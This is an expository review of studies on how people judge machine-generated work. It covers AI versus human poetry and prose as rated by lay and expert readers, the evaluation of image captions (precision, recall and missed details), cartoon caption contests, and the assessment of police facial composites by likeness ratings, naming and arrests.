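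In a 2018 test of the program Deep-speare, the machine's poems did better on rhyme and metre, while the human poems did better on emotion and readability. By the time of ChatGPT 3.5, the machine's poems were more readable than the human ones, and lay readers had come to prefer them. This shift would make sense if lay readers mainly reward poems they can follow, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the evidence is only suggestive.

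Marklová and colleagues ran an experiment in Czech, a language that makes up less than 1% of the usual training data. They cut existing poems after a stanza or so and asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza. Each reader saw either the model's stanza or the poet's, never both. The 126 readers were native speakers, mostly university students and acquaintances of the researchers. They named the right author 45.8% of the time, close to the English result and slightly below chance. They liked the AI stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on a five-step scale, against 1.4 for the poets' stanzas.

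The differences between types of verse also fit the idea that lay readers reward clarity. For contemporary verse, readers thought the AI stanzas made much more sense than the human ones (2.5 against 1.6), and they identified the author correctly only 40% of the time. For nonsense verse, where both made about equally little sense, they were right 51% of the time. But the design may have handicapped the human poets, because a stanza from the middle of a poem can seem obscure when read without the lines before it.

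The Hebrew experiment tested whether more practised readers would do better. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, spent seven months coaching GPT-4 through drafts, criticism and revision, as in a poetry workshop. The model generated the pen name Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher later released a collection of its poems. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read three of its poems and three by established poets. They judged the human poems to be written by a human 54% of the time, and the AI poems to be written by a human 52% of the time.

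With only six poems per reader, the margin of error on that two-point difference runs from −14 to +18 points, so these readers may have had a modest ability that the test missed. The researchers also picked the poems from a larger batch to avoid near-duplicates, which would have hidden repetition, one of the easiest signs of a machine. Still, the result doesn't depend on jingling rhymes, because the model never learned to rhyme reliably in Hebrew and wrote free verse. Davis's rule would not have helped readers spot its poems.

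Readers in three languages have failed to identify AI poems. There is less evidence that readers prefer them. The English and Czech experiments found this preference, but Tohar and colleagues didn't ask readers how good the poems were.

### Do people like a work because they think a person made it?

In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers to guess which were which. The human works ranged from Renaissance panels to digital illustration, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious faults such as mangled hands. More than 11,000 people took part and named their favourite picture at the end. The median participant classified 60% of the pictures correctly.

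Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had both named a favourite picture and judged who made it. These people called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how readily each person called pictures human-made and how human-made each picture looked to people in general, a picture was 22.1 percentage points more likely to be judged human-made by someone whose favourite it was. The gap was almost the same for AI pictures (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), and it was positive for all 50 pictures. People recognising famous paintings they loved therefore can't fully explain it. Among people who had seen none of the pictures before, the gap was 22.6 points.

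Knowledge of art and suspicion of AI gave people little protection. Those who described art as their job or greatest passion were more accurate overall, at 67%, but their gap was about as large as anyone's. The gap was similar for people who said they had mainly looked for small errors. Among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed that a person had made it.

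The same researchers reanalysed ratings from the 230 people in Porter and Machery's second study who had seen no author credit. Each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of calling it human. The figure was nearly identical for AI and human poems. The reanalysis uses Porter and Machery's own data, so it isn't a replication, but it quantifies their explanation.

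These readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human ones. Each extra point of liking went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in how often they called a poem human, so they should have called the AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often. The difference was only 6 points (61% against 55%). They may have noticed something machine-like about the AI poems, but their liking for the poems outweighed it. Ten poems are too few to establish this.

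These findings don't establish what causes what, because nobody manipulated how much people liked the pictures or poems. Suppose a reader loves a poem about the sea and says that a person wrote it. She may have been moved and concluded that only a person could have moved her, which is Porter and Machery's explanation. She may have decided early on that a person wrote it and enjoyed it more because of that. Something else about the poem, such as a sense that every word was deliberate, may have produced both reactions. Or she may have wanted her second answer to fit her first. Chen and colleagues describe all four possibilities and can't rule out any of them.

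The label experiment shows that the second process is strong enough to matter. Assigned labels changed ratings by 0.81 points, and readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI. The order of the questions doesn't settle which process was at work either. People named their favourite picture after judging who had made the pictures, whereas the poetry readers rated each poem before judging its author. But the consent form had told the poetry readers that the study was about authorship, so they could have been guessing who wrote each poem as they rated it.

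Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that might distinguish between two of the explanations. Psychologists have found that a good mood influences people's judgments less once something reminds them of its real cause, such as the weather. If readers treat their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a human wrote it, a similar reminder should weaken the link between liking the poem and calling it human. If they instead enjoy the poem because they already believe a human wrote it, the reminder should have little effect.

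### Trained writers against general readers

Porter and Machery's readers had little experience of poetry, and the Czech sample included few professionals. The best evidence on expertise comes from prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete works.

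The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair containing their own work. The judges chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the original author's style. For the style question, they also saw a real passage by that author.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt, then

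odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p]

A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. The formula squares the odds, so the ratios look more extreme than the judges' actual preferences. A ratio of 8.16 means that judges chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, or slightly less than three times as often as the human one. In the table, the percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the odds ratios, while those for fine-tuned AI come from the paper.

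| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

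When the models had only instructions and examples, trained writers rated the human excerpt higher for quality nearly three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI excerpt. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI excerpt.

The kappas suggest that the two groups arrived at their preferences differently. When two trained writers judged the quality of fine-tuned excerpts, they gave the same verdict on about 84% of pairs (kappa 0.67). The writers preferred the AI by a modest margin overall, but they largely agreed on in which pairs the AI's excerpt was better. Two general readers agreed on about 63% of pairs, but their overall preference for the AI would have produced 58% agreement by itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, which may be right, but they didn't retest the readers to check. The writers may agree because they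 see more in a text, or because they learned the same preferences in similar classrooms.

The trained writers seem to have liked the fine-tuned excerpts more partly because these sounded less recognisably like AI. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the higher a text's AI score on the detector, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever the detector was picking up.

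*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same line of experiments, with the same 28 expert judges, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. It uses 131 lay judges and settles each pair by majority vote. Experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs when the AI had only a prompt, and the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs after fine-tuning. Lay judges preferred the AI excerpt both times, in 56.0% and 68.9% of pairs. Majority voting exaggerates the preference found in individual choices, which is why the experts' 82.7% is higher than the 73% in the table.

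The second paper also examines the judges' reasons. Lay judges praised writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. Experts wrote more, quoted more, and discussed point of view, imagery and what the characters wanted. But the difference isn't absolute. In interviews after the experiment, one trained writer admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having picked the easier text over the more original one. Another was "pretty horrified" to learn which excerpts were AI-generated.

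The experiment's design limits what the reversal proves. Early-career writers wrote the human excerpts for $75 each, imitating other authors rather than using their own voices. The fine-tuned model had trained on an author's entire output, while the writers received 20 passages, although they could choose whom to imitate and may have known the books. The first AI condition used three models and 50 authors and the second used one model and 30 authors, so fine-tuning was not the only difference between them. Readers also can't judge plot, or whether a voice holds up for 300 pages, from a 450-word excerpt. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to maintain that trained readers always prefer human prose.

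### Why the studies conflict

Results vary as much for AI stories as for poems. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In one collection, business students preferred a small language model's film synopses to those by ordinary people 58% of the time. In another, literary experts preferred stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 to stories from *The New Yorker* only 2% of the time.

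Marco and colleagues argue that readers look for different things. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of themes and swings in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, and noted which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, responded to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, responded to the range of themes, rhetorical variety and emotional movement. This split emerged even though the models had no information about who was an expert.

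The texts varied as well as the judges' expertise. The experts in these collections compared professional authors with large models, whereas the business students compared ordinary people with a small one. The fall from 58% to 2% may therefore reflect the quality of the human writing as well as the taste of the judges. The division of readers into two groups has a similar problem, because readers in different collections read different texts, and someone whose texts all had the same range of themes couldn't show an interest in thematic range. The prose experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids this problem because both kinds of judge saw the same pairs. It supports the main claim, since the groups disagreed about the prompted excerpts. It also shows that the disagreement depends on the text, since it shrank when the excerpts no longer read like machine writing.

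Marco and colleagues included no poems, but the same three questions help explain the poetry results: who wrote the human texts, which model wrote the others, and who judged them. Porter and Machery asked people who rarely read poetry to judge difficult poems by famous poets against clear, conventional ones by a model. Almost everything about that design favoured the model on ratings, except the poets' fame, which most of the readers couldn't see.

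### Whose verdict says which is better?

There is a case for trusting lay readers over experts when the two disagree. Most poems and novels are written for people without a writing degree, so a text those people enjoy more serves its purpose better, and they aren't mistaken about what they enjoy. Experts' standards also change with fashion and training, and experts can agree because they went to similar schools. The experts in the prose experiment would presumably have said beforehand that they valued human writing for something a machine couldn't supply, but when they couldn't see the labels, they chose the fine-tuned model's writing more often than not.

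Experts may be better judges because some qualities take skill or time to notice. Davis thinks it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than its imitation, because one could measure how much richer and more sophisticated it is. Porter and Machery also say that the human poems reward study in a way that the AI poems may not. An online judge who reads ten poems for about two dollars has little reason to study any of them, so the experiment measured first impressions. A poem that is pleasant at first may become tedious with rereading. Showing each poem once also makes repetition across poems harder to notice. Davis noticed that ChatGPT's five imitations of Eliot all contain the word "city" or "cityscape", which would matter much more to someone reading a whole book of them than to someone reading one.

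These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Davis himself says that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable, even though the other poem is better. A greeting-card company should ask lay readers which verse they enjoy. The editor of a literary magazine needs to know which poem rewards close reading, and lay readers' first impressions are weak evidence of that. Problems arise when researchers ask judges to rate "overall quality" without defining it, or when a developer treats lay verdicts as a general measure of good writing and trains a model towards popular taste.

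Researchers could test the experts' claim about depth by giving lay readers a few human and AI poems to keep for a month, with help understanding the difficult ones, and then asking again which they preferred. If the readers no longer preferred the AI poems, that would support the experts by the lay readers' own standard. If they still did, the experts would need a reason to call the human poems better other than the pleasure they eventually give.

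## How well do people judge image captions?

Someone judging a caption, unlike someone judging a poem, can check it against a picture. A caption can fail by including something false, leaving out something important, or being hard to read. Researchers measure falsehoods and omissions separately. **Precision** is the share of a caption's claims that are true of the picture, and **recall** is the share of the picture's important facts that the caption includes.

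### Two captions for one photograph

Suppose a photograph contains ten facts worth including. There is a woman, her coat is red, there is a dog, the dog is brown, they are on a beach, it is raining, there is a pier, a man on the pier is waving, there is a boat at sea, and the boat is on fire. Two models describe it:

- Caption A: "A woman in a red coat is on a beach with a brown dog."
- Caption B: "A woman in a blue coat is on a rainy beach with a brown dog. There is a pier, and a boat at sea is on fire."

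| | Claims | True claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 5 | 5 | 5/5 = 100% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Caption B | 9 | 8 | 8/9 = 89% | 8/10 = 80% |

A judge who checks caption A against the photograph word by word will find nothing wrong. To notice what it omits, the judge has to decide what matters in the photograph and then look for it in the caption. The blue coat in caption B is an easier error to catch because the caption mentions it, so the judge can check that detail against the photograph.

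Recall also depends on who wrote the list of facts. If someone adds ten trivial ones that neither caption includes, such as the pebbles and the clouds, recall falls to 25% for A and 40% for B, while precision stays the same. Some facts also matter more than others, but the photograph doesn't show how much more. If the fire counts as much as five ordinary facts, recall is 5/14 (36%) for A and 12/14 (86%) for B.

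### Why missing details escape notice

People are generally worse at noticing what is absent than what is present. They find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but they take longer to find a plain circle among lined ones as more lined circles are added. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* describes broad evidence that people judge by the information they have and ignore what somebody could have told them but didn't. Alerting them to the gap helps. Similarly, *Making Absence Visible* (2026) found that people viewing data displays noticed missing information far more often when a prompt made them think about what they should expect to see.

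The evidence from captions fits this, although it is less direct. In *PoSh* (2025), people judged detailed image descriptions for mistakes and omissions, and they agreed less about omissions. Agreement among student judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.51 for mistakes and 0.41 for omissions, and experts' scores correlated at 0.73 and 0.50. Some judges may have overlooked what was missing, while others may have noticed it but thought it unimportant, and the agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

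AI judges seem to need help spotting omissions too. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained captioning models on AI judges' verdicts. When the judge had a checklist written for each picture, the trained model's captions beat the untrained model's 67.6% of the time. When the judge had four general criteria, such as clarity and informativeness, the figure was only 55.6%, even though that judge could see the picture. Their explanation is that general criteria give a judge nothing fixed to check a caption against, which makes a missing object harder to notice.

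### Short captions: people ahead in 2021

The scoring system THumB made judges consider omissions explicitly. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 500 everyday photographs, each with one caption written by an online worker and four by models of the time. Judges scored each caption's precision and recall from 1 to 5. The total was the average of the two scores, minus penalties for clumsy English, wordiness or offensive descriptions of people.

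One rule kept judges from penalizing the same error twice. When a model described a photograph of an otter and two frisbees as a dog playing with a frisbee, the judges took points off precision, then corrected the errors in their heads before scoring recall. (By that rule, caption B above would have a recall of 90%, because it did include the coat.) For recall, the judges also found it useful to ask what picture the caption would lead a reader to imagine. If many very different pictures would fit, the caption had left out too much.

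| | Human captions | Best model (VinVL-large) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4.82 | 4.54 |
| Recall | 4.35 | 3.97 |
| THumB total | 4.56 | 4.25 |
| CIDEr, a word-overlap score | 111.5 | 141.8 |

Human captions scored higher than machine captions on both precision and recall, with a larger gap on recall. The models tended to leave out whatever was unusual about a picture. For one picture, two models correctly described a red fire hydrant spraying water on a street, but only the human caption included the rainbow. CIDEr scored both machine captions higher than the human one. Human captions ranked 250th on the public leaderboard that used CIDEr.

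Writing quality hardly affected the result. The average penalty for clumsy English was about 0.01 points, and the human captions lost slightly more than the models' did.

Kappa was high, at 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, but the second judge saw the first judge's scores and changed them only where necessary. These figures therefore mostly reflect how rarely the second judge changed a score. Two judges working separately would probably have agreed less. All the judges had also helped write the rules.

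### Long captions: people lose their lead

The captions in that kind of collection average about ten words. Newer models write whole paragraphs. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared captions from 14 of these models with each other and with long, carefully written human descriptions. The judges were graduate students in language technology, including four of the researchers. They first scored each caption from 1 to 5, but the scores were inconsistent because nearly every caption covered the main content and the rest was hard to score. So they switched to comparing captions in pairs.

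By February 2025 they had made 6,522 comparisons, averaging 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours in total. When different judges repeated 400 of the comparisons, they agreed 78% of the time. If each caption in a pair is equally likely to win, that is a kappa of about 0.56, compared with roughly 0.1 for the general readers who judged the quality of AI prose.

With ties counted as a possible verdict, judges agreed on 81% of pairs when one model was much better than the other, but on only 62% when the two models were neighbours in the ranking. Human judges can therefore tell a good captioning model from a poor one fairly easily, but they have more trouble ranking the best ones, which is usually what developers want to know.

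Cheng and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement to differing views of which parts of a picture deserve emphasis, not to mistakes. This explanation is plausible, since such differences could also account for the lower agreement on omissions in *PoSh*, but they reported no retest that would rule out carelessness.

GPT-4o's captions matched or beat the human ones, partly because people leave things out too. For one photograph, GPT-4o mentioned the posters in a window behind a docked yacht, and the human description didn't. The human advantage in recall had gone, though comparing this result with Kasai and colleagues' doesn't measure progress precisely, because the two studies used different pictures and human captions.

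In 2026, Huang and colleagues recruited expert annotators to compare captions by their small, 7-billion-parameter model, three other models and people. The annotators chose the small model's captions in 70% of the comparisons that included one, and preferred them to the human captions overall. The human captions were at an unusual disadvantage, because people had described the pictures aloud and tended to skip labels that were hard to pronounce, such as the rapper's name "6ix9ine". A language model had then rewritten what they said. The human captions still gave more accurate counts of objects than the models' captions did.

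A caption can beat a human-written one and still be incomplete. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model compare five models' captions of the same 500 pictures and list apparent omissions and errors. Human judges then confirmed or rejected the items that passed an automatic filter. For GPT-5.4, they confirmed 7,997 omissions and 996 false details, or about 16 and 2 per picture. These totals may count the same fault up to four times, once for each of the other models' captions, so there may be as few as 4 separate omissions and 0.5 false details per picture. Either way, omissions were much more common than false details.

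This method also works around the blind spot, because the judges only had to confirm omissions that the AI had proposed. It can't find anything that all five models missed, though. Together, the filter and the judges rejected about 40% of the proposed omissions.

### How length changes the judge's work

GPT-5.4's captions in that experiment averaged 372 words, and those of Lu and colleagues' own model averaged 1,511. A judge reading at a typical 240 words a minute would need five seconds to read two ten-word captions but more than twelve minutes to read two 1,511-word captions, and would still have to check them.

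Captions with more claims also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *HalDec-Bench* (2025) had workers judge captions one sentence at a time, and when the researchers rechecked 539 of the verdicts, 97% were correct. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a judge has an 86% chance of getting every sentence right in a five-sentence caption and a 54% chance in a twenty-sentence one. Accuracy may be lower in everyday judging, because workers could answer "unknown" and the researchers excluded those cases. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a later version, also warns that false details from strong models are often too subtle to notice at first glance.

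In *MIRCaps* (2026), people who had to judge a whole caption at once did much worse. When asked whether everything in a caption was in the picture, they reached a kappa of only 0.19, compared with 0.32 for captions of a single region and 0.79 for whether a caption had the general scene right. The 0.19 may exaggerate the problem, because kappa would be low even with careful judges if nearly all the captions passed the check. Still, false details are easy to catch only when there are few claims to check.

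Long captions do leave out less. Lu and colleagues' judges confirmed about half as many omissions for the 1,511-word captions as for GPT-5.4's, and about half as many false details. However, the judges worked for the developers, and the search for errors relied on comparing captions, so it may have missed false details about things that only the longest caption mentioned. In *MONET* (2026), people compared captions for 5,000 images after being warned that longer ones might sound detailed but include made-up things. They still rated the longer captions higher, either because those contained more or because they looked more thorough.

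People can still easily see large differences between captions of this length. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), five volunteers each picked the best of three captions for 100 images. One model received 78% of the 500 votes, and agreement between the volunteers was 0.66 (kappa). Their comments included complaints about what the weakest model had left out. Seeing a fuller caption alongside probably helped them by showing them what to look for.

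Reference captions have also become hard to write by hand. The references in *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) average 770 words, so the researchers had three models draft them and people correct the drafts. When a model had invented an object in a dark or blurry area, people usually deleted it instead of replacing it with something vaguer. They could see false details in the drafts, but they had to notice for themselves anything all three models had missed.

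### When the caption is a joke

Precision and recall are useless for judging a funny caption, because it isn't supposed to describe the picture. *The New Yorker* regularly publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015) explains that the editors choose three finalists and readers vote for the winner. One cartoon showed a man handing a woman a hot dog outside a pyramid. Two of the entries were "I'll admit, the grill marks really could pass for hieroglyphs" and "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" Comparing them with the picture won't settle which is funnier.

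Readers also rate the entries online as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) gathered more than 114 million of these ratings from about 250 contests, an average of 445,000 per contest and roughly 75 per caption. Averaging so many ratings removes most of the noise, but it also hides differences in taste. A joke that divides readers can score the same as one that everybody finds somewhat funny, whereas an editor can choose the divisive one.

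The crowd's favourites and the editors' finalists therefore reflect different judgements. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) records them separately and does not treat the crowd's ratings as the truth about what is funny. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) separates them less carefully. In its test, a model is told that one of two captions was a winner and the other is "less funny", and must pick the one people found funnier. But the editors chose which captions went to the vote, and readers might have preferred an entry that was left out.

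Models can partly predict these preferences. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, picked the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because models were doing fairly well, the researchers made a harder test, in which a model must find one of the ten top-rated captions among others ranked around 1,000th.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. It reports on a simple classifier trained on the text of the captions alone, without the cartoons. The classifier scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The finalists had come from the magazine and the other entries from a research platform, and the classifier had learned to recognise differences in formatting. The score then fell to 0.730, which is still well above chance, so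 a model can evidently predict a fair amount about which captions people choose without understanding the joke.

### Which part is checkable?

People can nearly always check whether a single claim about a picture is true. In *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026), three people chose the caption that best described an image. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.86 when the captions tested one element at a time, and 0.77 when they combined several. A caption that offers an opinion can't be checked against the picture in the same way. *Aesthetic Image Captioning From Weakly-Labelled Photographs* (Ghosal, Rana and Smolic, 2019) had people rate computer-written critiques of photographs. Four people with expertise in photography called 8% of one model's critiques good, while eleven without it called 28% good. The sample was only 25 pictures, so those percentages amount to two critiques and seven.

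Anyone can check whether caption A mentions the burning boat, but whether it should depends on what the caption is for. For this reason, Kasai and colleagues let users of their scores change the weights. Cheng and colleagues told their judges to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person, which gives everyone the same purpose and probably removes some of the disagreement. Caption B is clearly better for that person because it mentions the burning boat. A shop selling the coat would be better off with caption A, which gets the colour right.

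## How do opinions of facial composites and routes compare with what happens when they are used?

Police publish a facial composite hoping that someone who knows the suspect will identify them, and travellers use directions to reach a destination. In both cases, researchers can collect people's opinions of the output and also record what happens when somebody uses it. The opinions and results are related, but too loosely for one to substitute for the other.

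### How a witness builds a face

A witness has often seen the offender only once. With the older computer systems, she builds the face from memory one feature at a time. In *The Value of Whole-Face Procedures*, Frowd, Portch and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, PRO-fit, on 96 staff and students at the University of Leeds. Each participant watched a 30-to-60-second clip from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, which none of them followed, and came back either three to four hours or two days later.

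An interviewer who had not seen the clips asked the participant to think back to the scene, describe the face, and then go over each feature again to recall anything more. She entered the description into PRO-fit, which found about 20 suitable examples of each feature in its library and assembled a first face. The participant then told her which features to swap, move, resize or darken until no further change seemed to help. The process took about 50 minutes.

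The weak point of a facial composite is the description it is based on. Frowd and colleagues cite research in which people recalled only four or five details of a face immediately after seeing it, and other work in which they recalled even fewer a day or a week later. Recognition lasts better, declining quickly at first but hardly at all between two days and a month.

Newer systems therefore ask the witness to recognise a face rather than describe it. EvoFIT, which the psychologist Charlie Frowd helped to develop, shows her a screen of faces, and she picks the ones most like the offender. The program combines her choices into new faces, and she repeats the process to bring the face closer to the one she remembers. She can then adjust the whole face with sliders for qualities such as weight, age and health. In the current version, she works only on the area around the eyes, nose and mouth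 until near the end, when she adds the hair and ears. Frowd, Skelton and colleagues (2025) report in *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* that working this way produced better composites.

Researchers have also evolved faces with neural networks that learn from a collection of portraits to generate realistic new ones. In an early example, *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity* (Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths, 2018), groups of ten people ranked generated portraits by resemblance to a target, such as Barack Obama. The program then generated a new set, shifted towards what the highly ranked portraits had in common, and the process was repeated for ten rounds. The researchers compared the results to police sketches, but they didn't test whether anyone else could recognise the faces.

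### A likeness or a name?

Researchers evaluate composites in two main ways. In a likeness rating, judges score how closely the composite resembles the target, usually with a photograph of the target beside it. In a naming test, people who already know the target try to identify them from the composite alone. Naming is closer to what happens in an investigation, where a witness who does not know the offender helps make the composite, and someone who does know the offender recognizes it and phones the police.

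Naming is also a much harsher test. In the *EastEnders* experiment, 48 regular viewers each saw 12 composites of the show's characters, mixed with six of other people so that they couldn't assume every face was familiar. They correctly named the characters from 12.2% of the composites and 97.2% of the photographs. In *Cross-age effects on forensic face construction*, people gave the right name in 52 of 640 attempts with composites and 603 of 640 with photographs. Naming rates fall sharply as the delay between seeing the face and building the composite grows. Frowd, in *A decade of evolving composite techniques*, puts typical naming for sketches and feature systems at about 20% after a short delay and about 5% after a delay of a day or two, which is usually the shortest delay in police work.

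A facial composite can get decent likeness ratings even when hardly anyone could name the face, because comparing it with a photograph is easier than recognizing the person from it. *Not the norm*, a study of how people judge likeness, describes this judgment as comparing a picture with the observer's own stored impression of the person. Someone who has never met the person has no such impression and can only compare the composite with the photograph.

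In Frowd and colleagues' account of EvoFIT, the central part of the face is what matters when police and the public try to recognise a composite. To take an invented example, suppose a composite gets a man's hairline and jaw right but his eyes wrong. A stranger comparing it with his photograph sees the same haircut and outline, and gives it 70 out of 100. His sister has seen him with different haircuts but never with those eyes, so she doesn't recognise him.

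Researchers can narrow the gap between ratings and naming by asking people who know the target to give the ratings. *An evaluation of post-production facial composite enhancement techniques* used familiar participants for both naming and similarity ratings. Other studies rely on ratings alone. In *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?*, 52 psychology students rated the likeness of 32 composites. This design can show whether alcohol makes composites look less like the target, but not whether it makes people less likely to name the target.

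The case for likeness ratings is that people often name too few composites for naming rates to be informative. If people name 5% of one system's composites, 100 attempts yield about five correct names. A system twice as good would yield about ten, and luck could easily produce that difference. Frowd had this problem when comparing PRO-fit with FACES, a system popular in the United States. People named the composites very poorly, but PRO-fit did better on cued naming, sorting and likeness ratings. The ratings therefore agreed with the other measures about which system was better, even though unprompted naming revealed little. This agreement was about two systems, averaged over many faces, so it doesn't show that ratings can predict which individual face somebody will recognise.

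Naming also depends on how people look at the picture. In the *EastEnders* experiment, viewers looked at each composite from the front and then from the side, which makes the face seem long and thin. Naming rose from 12.5% to 21.3% for the group of composites whose makers had worked within hours of seeing the face and had first thought about the target's personality. A second chance to guess can't fully explain the rise, because naming changed by no more than about two points in the other groups. The gain was statistically borderline, but if it is real, people can fail to recognise a composite because of the angle they view it from.

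### From names to arrests

EvoFIT's history shows the value of testing composites by naming, because the naming rates let its designers tell which changes helped. People could name only about 5% of the faces produced by early versions, little better than with the older systems, even though the idea behind EvoFIT seemed very good. Blurring the hair and ears during construction and adding the whole-face sliders raised naming to about 25% for faces seen two days earlier. Hiding the hair and ears completely and shortening the interview raised it to 45%.

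Police have also tested composites in real cases. In Derbyshire, somebody offered a name in 44% of cases, but only 19.3% led to an arrest. In a later Humberside Police trial of the improved version, 60% of composites led to an identification, and 29% of those cases ended in a conviction, or about 17% of all the composites.

Frowd and colleagues estimate that EvoFIT has led to 5,000 identifications and 1,500 convictions in more than 8,500 investigations. These figures are projections from the field trials, not counts of actual cases, and they match the Humberside rates almost exactly (60% of 8,500 is 5,100, and 29% of those is about 1,480). Other forces may have done worse, especially with earlier versions. The estimate also comes from the system's developers, and the trials had no comparison group of similar cases in which the police used another system or no composite.

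The gap between 44% and 19.3% includes people whom somebody named wrongly. Frowd and colleagues argue that wrong names can be useful because they let detectives rule people out. That may well be true, but an innocent person first has to come under suspicion, and a correct-naming rate doesn't measure that harm.

### Sixteen composites and a line-up

One early generative system allows opinions and results to be compared face by face. *CG-GAN* (Zaltron, Zurlo and Risi, 2020) used a generative model trained on photographs of celebrities. The model turns a long list of numbers into a face, and small changes to the numbers change the face slightly. A user starts with nine random faces and selects the most promising ones. The program averages the numbers behind the selected faces to produce a new face, and varies others at random. The user can also lock a feature that already looks right, such as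 a beard, and keep changing the rest.

Thirteen people made 16 composites of four target faces in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Then 27 evaluators scored each composite's similarity to its target from 0 to 100, and another 28 people tried to pick the target out of a line-up of five similar faces. At least half of these people picked the right face for 10 of the 16 composites, and at least three-quarters did so for seven. Those rates are well above the 20% expected from guessing, but the task differed from naming a face because people didn't need to know the target and the right answer was always one of the five faces shown.

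Similarity scores evidently helped predict line-up results, but not well enough to rely on for a single face. Across the 16 composites, the two correlate at about 0.57, calculated from the published figures. One composite scored only 27 for similarity, against an average of 47.5, but six of seven people matched it to the right face. Another scored 56, and only three of seven got it right. With only 16 composites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The line-up results are also imprecise because only seven people tried to match each composite, which tends to make the correlation look weaker than it is.

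Individual similarity scores were also unstable. When six evaluators rescored the composites 72 hours later, their scores changed by more than 20 points on average, and sometimes by more than 50. Averaging 27 people's scores removes most of that noise, but all of it remains when a police officer asks one colleague whether a composite is any good.

The makers gave their own composites higher scores than the evaluators did in 75% of cases, and in the rest the difference was marginal. Zaltron and colleagues suggest that some composites were poor because their makers were satisfied too early and stopped. Forgetting can't explain this, because the makers could see the target the whole time. This is a problem for police work, where the witness who makes the composite is also the only person who can compare it with the face.

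The experiment was also easier than a real case because Zaltron and colleagues generated the target faces with the same model that the makers used, so the model could certainly produce them. A real suspect may have a scar, which a model trained only on the faces of unscarred celebrities may be unable to reproduce.

### Faces that look like photographs

Diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing random noise, can now produce composites that look like photographs. *Gen-AI Police Sketches with Stable Diffusion* (2025) compared three versions that start from a written description and a first sketch. *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a third input, a surveillance image too blurred to identify anyone. Its system also shows the witness the closest match from a database of real faces after each attempt, so she can decide what to change.

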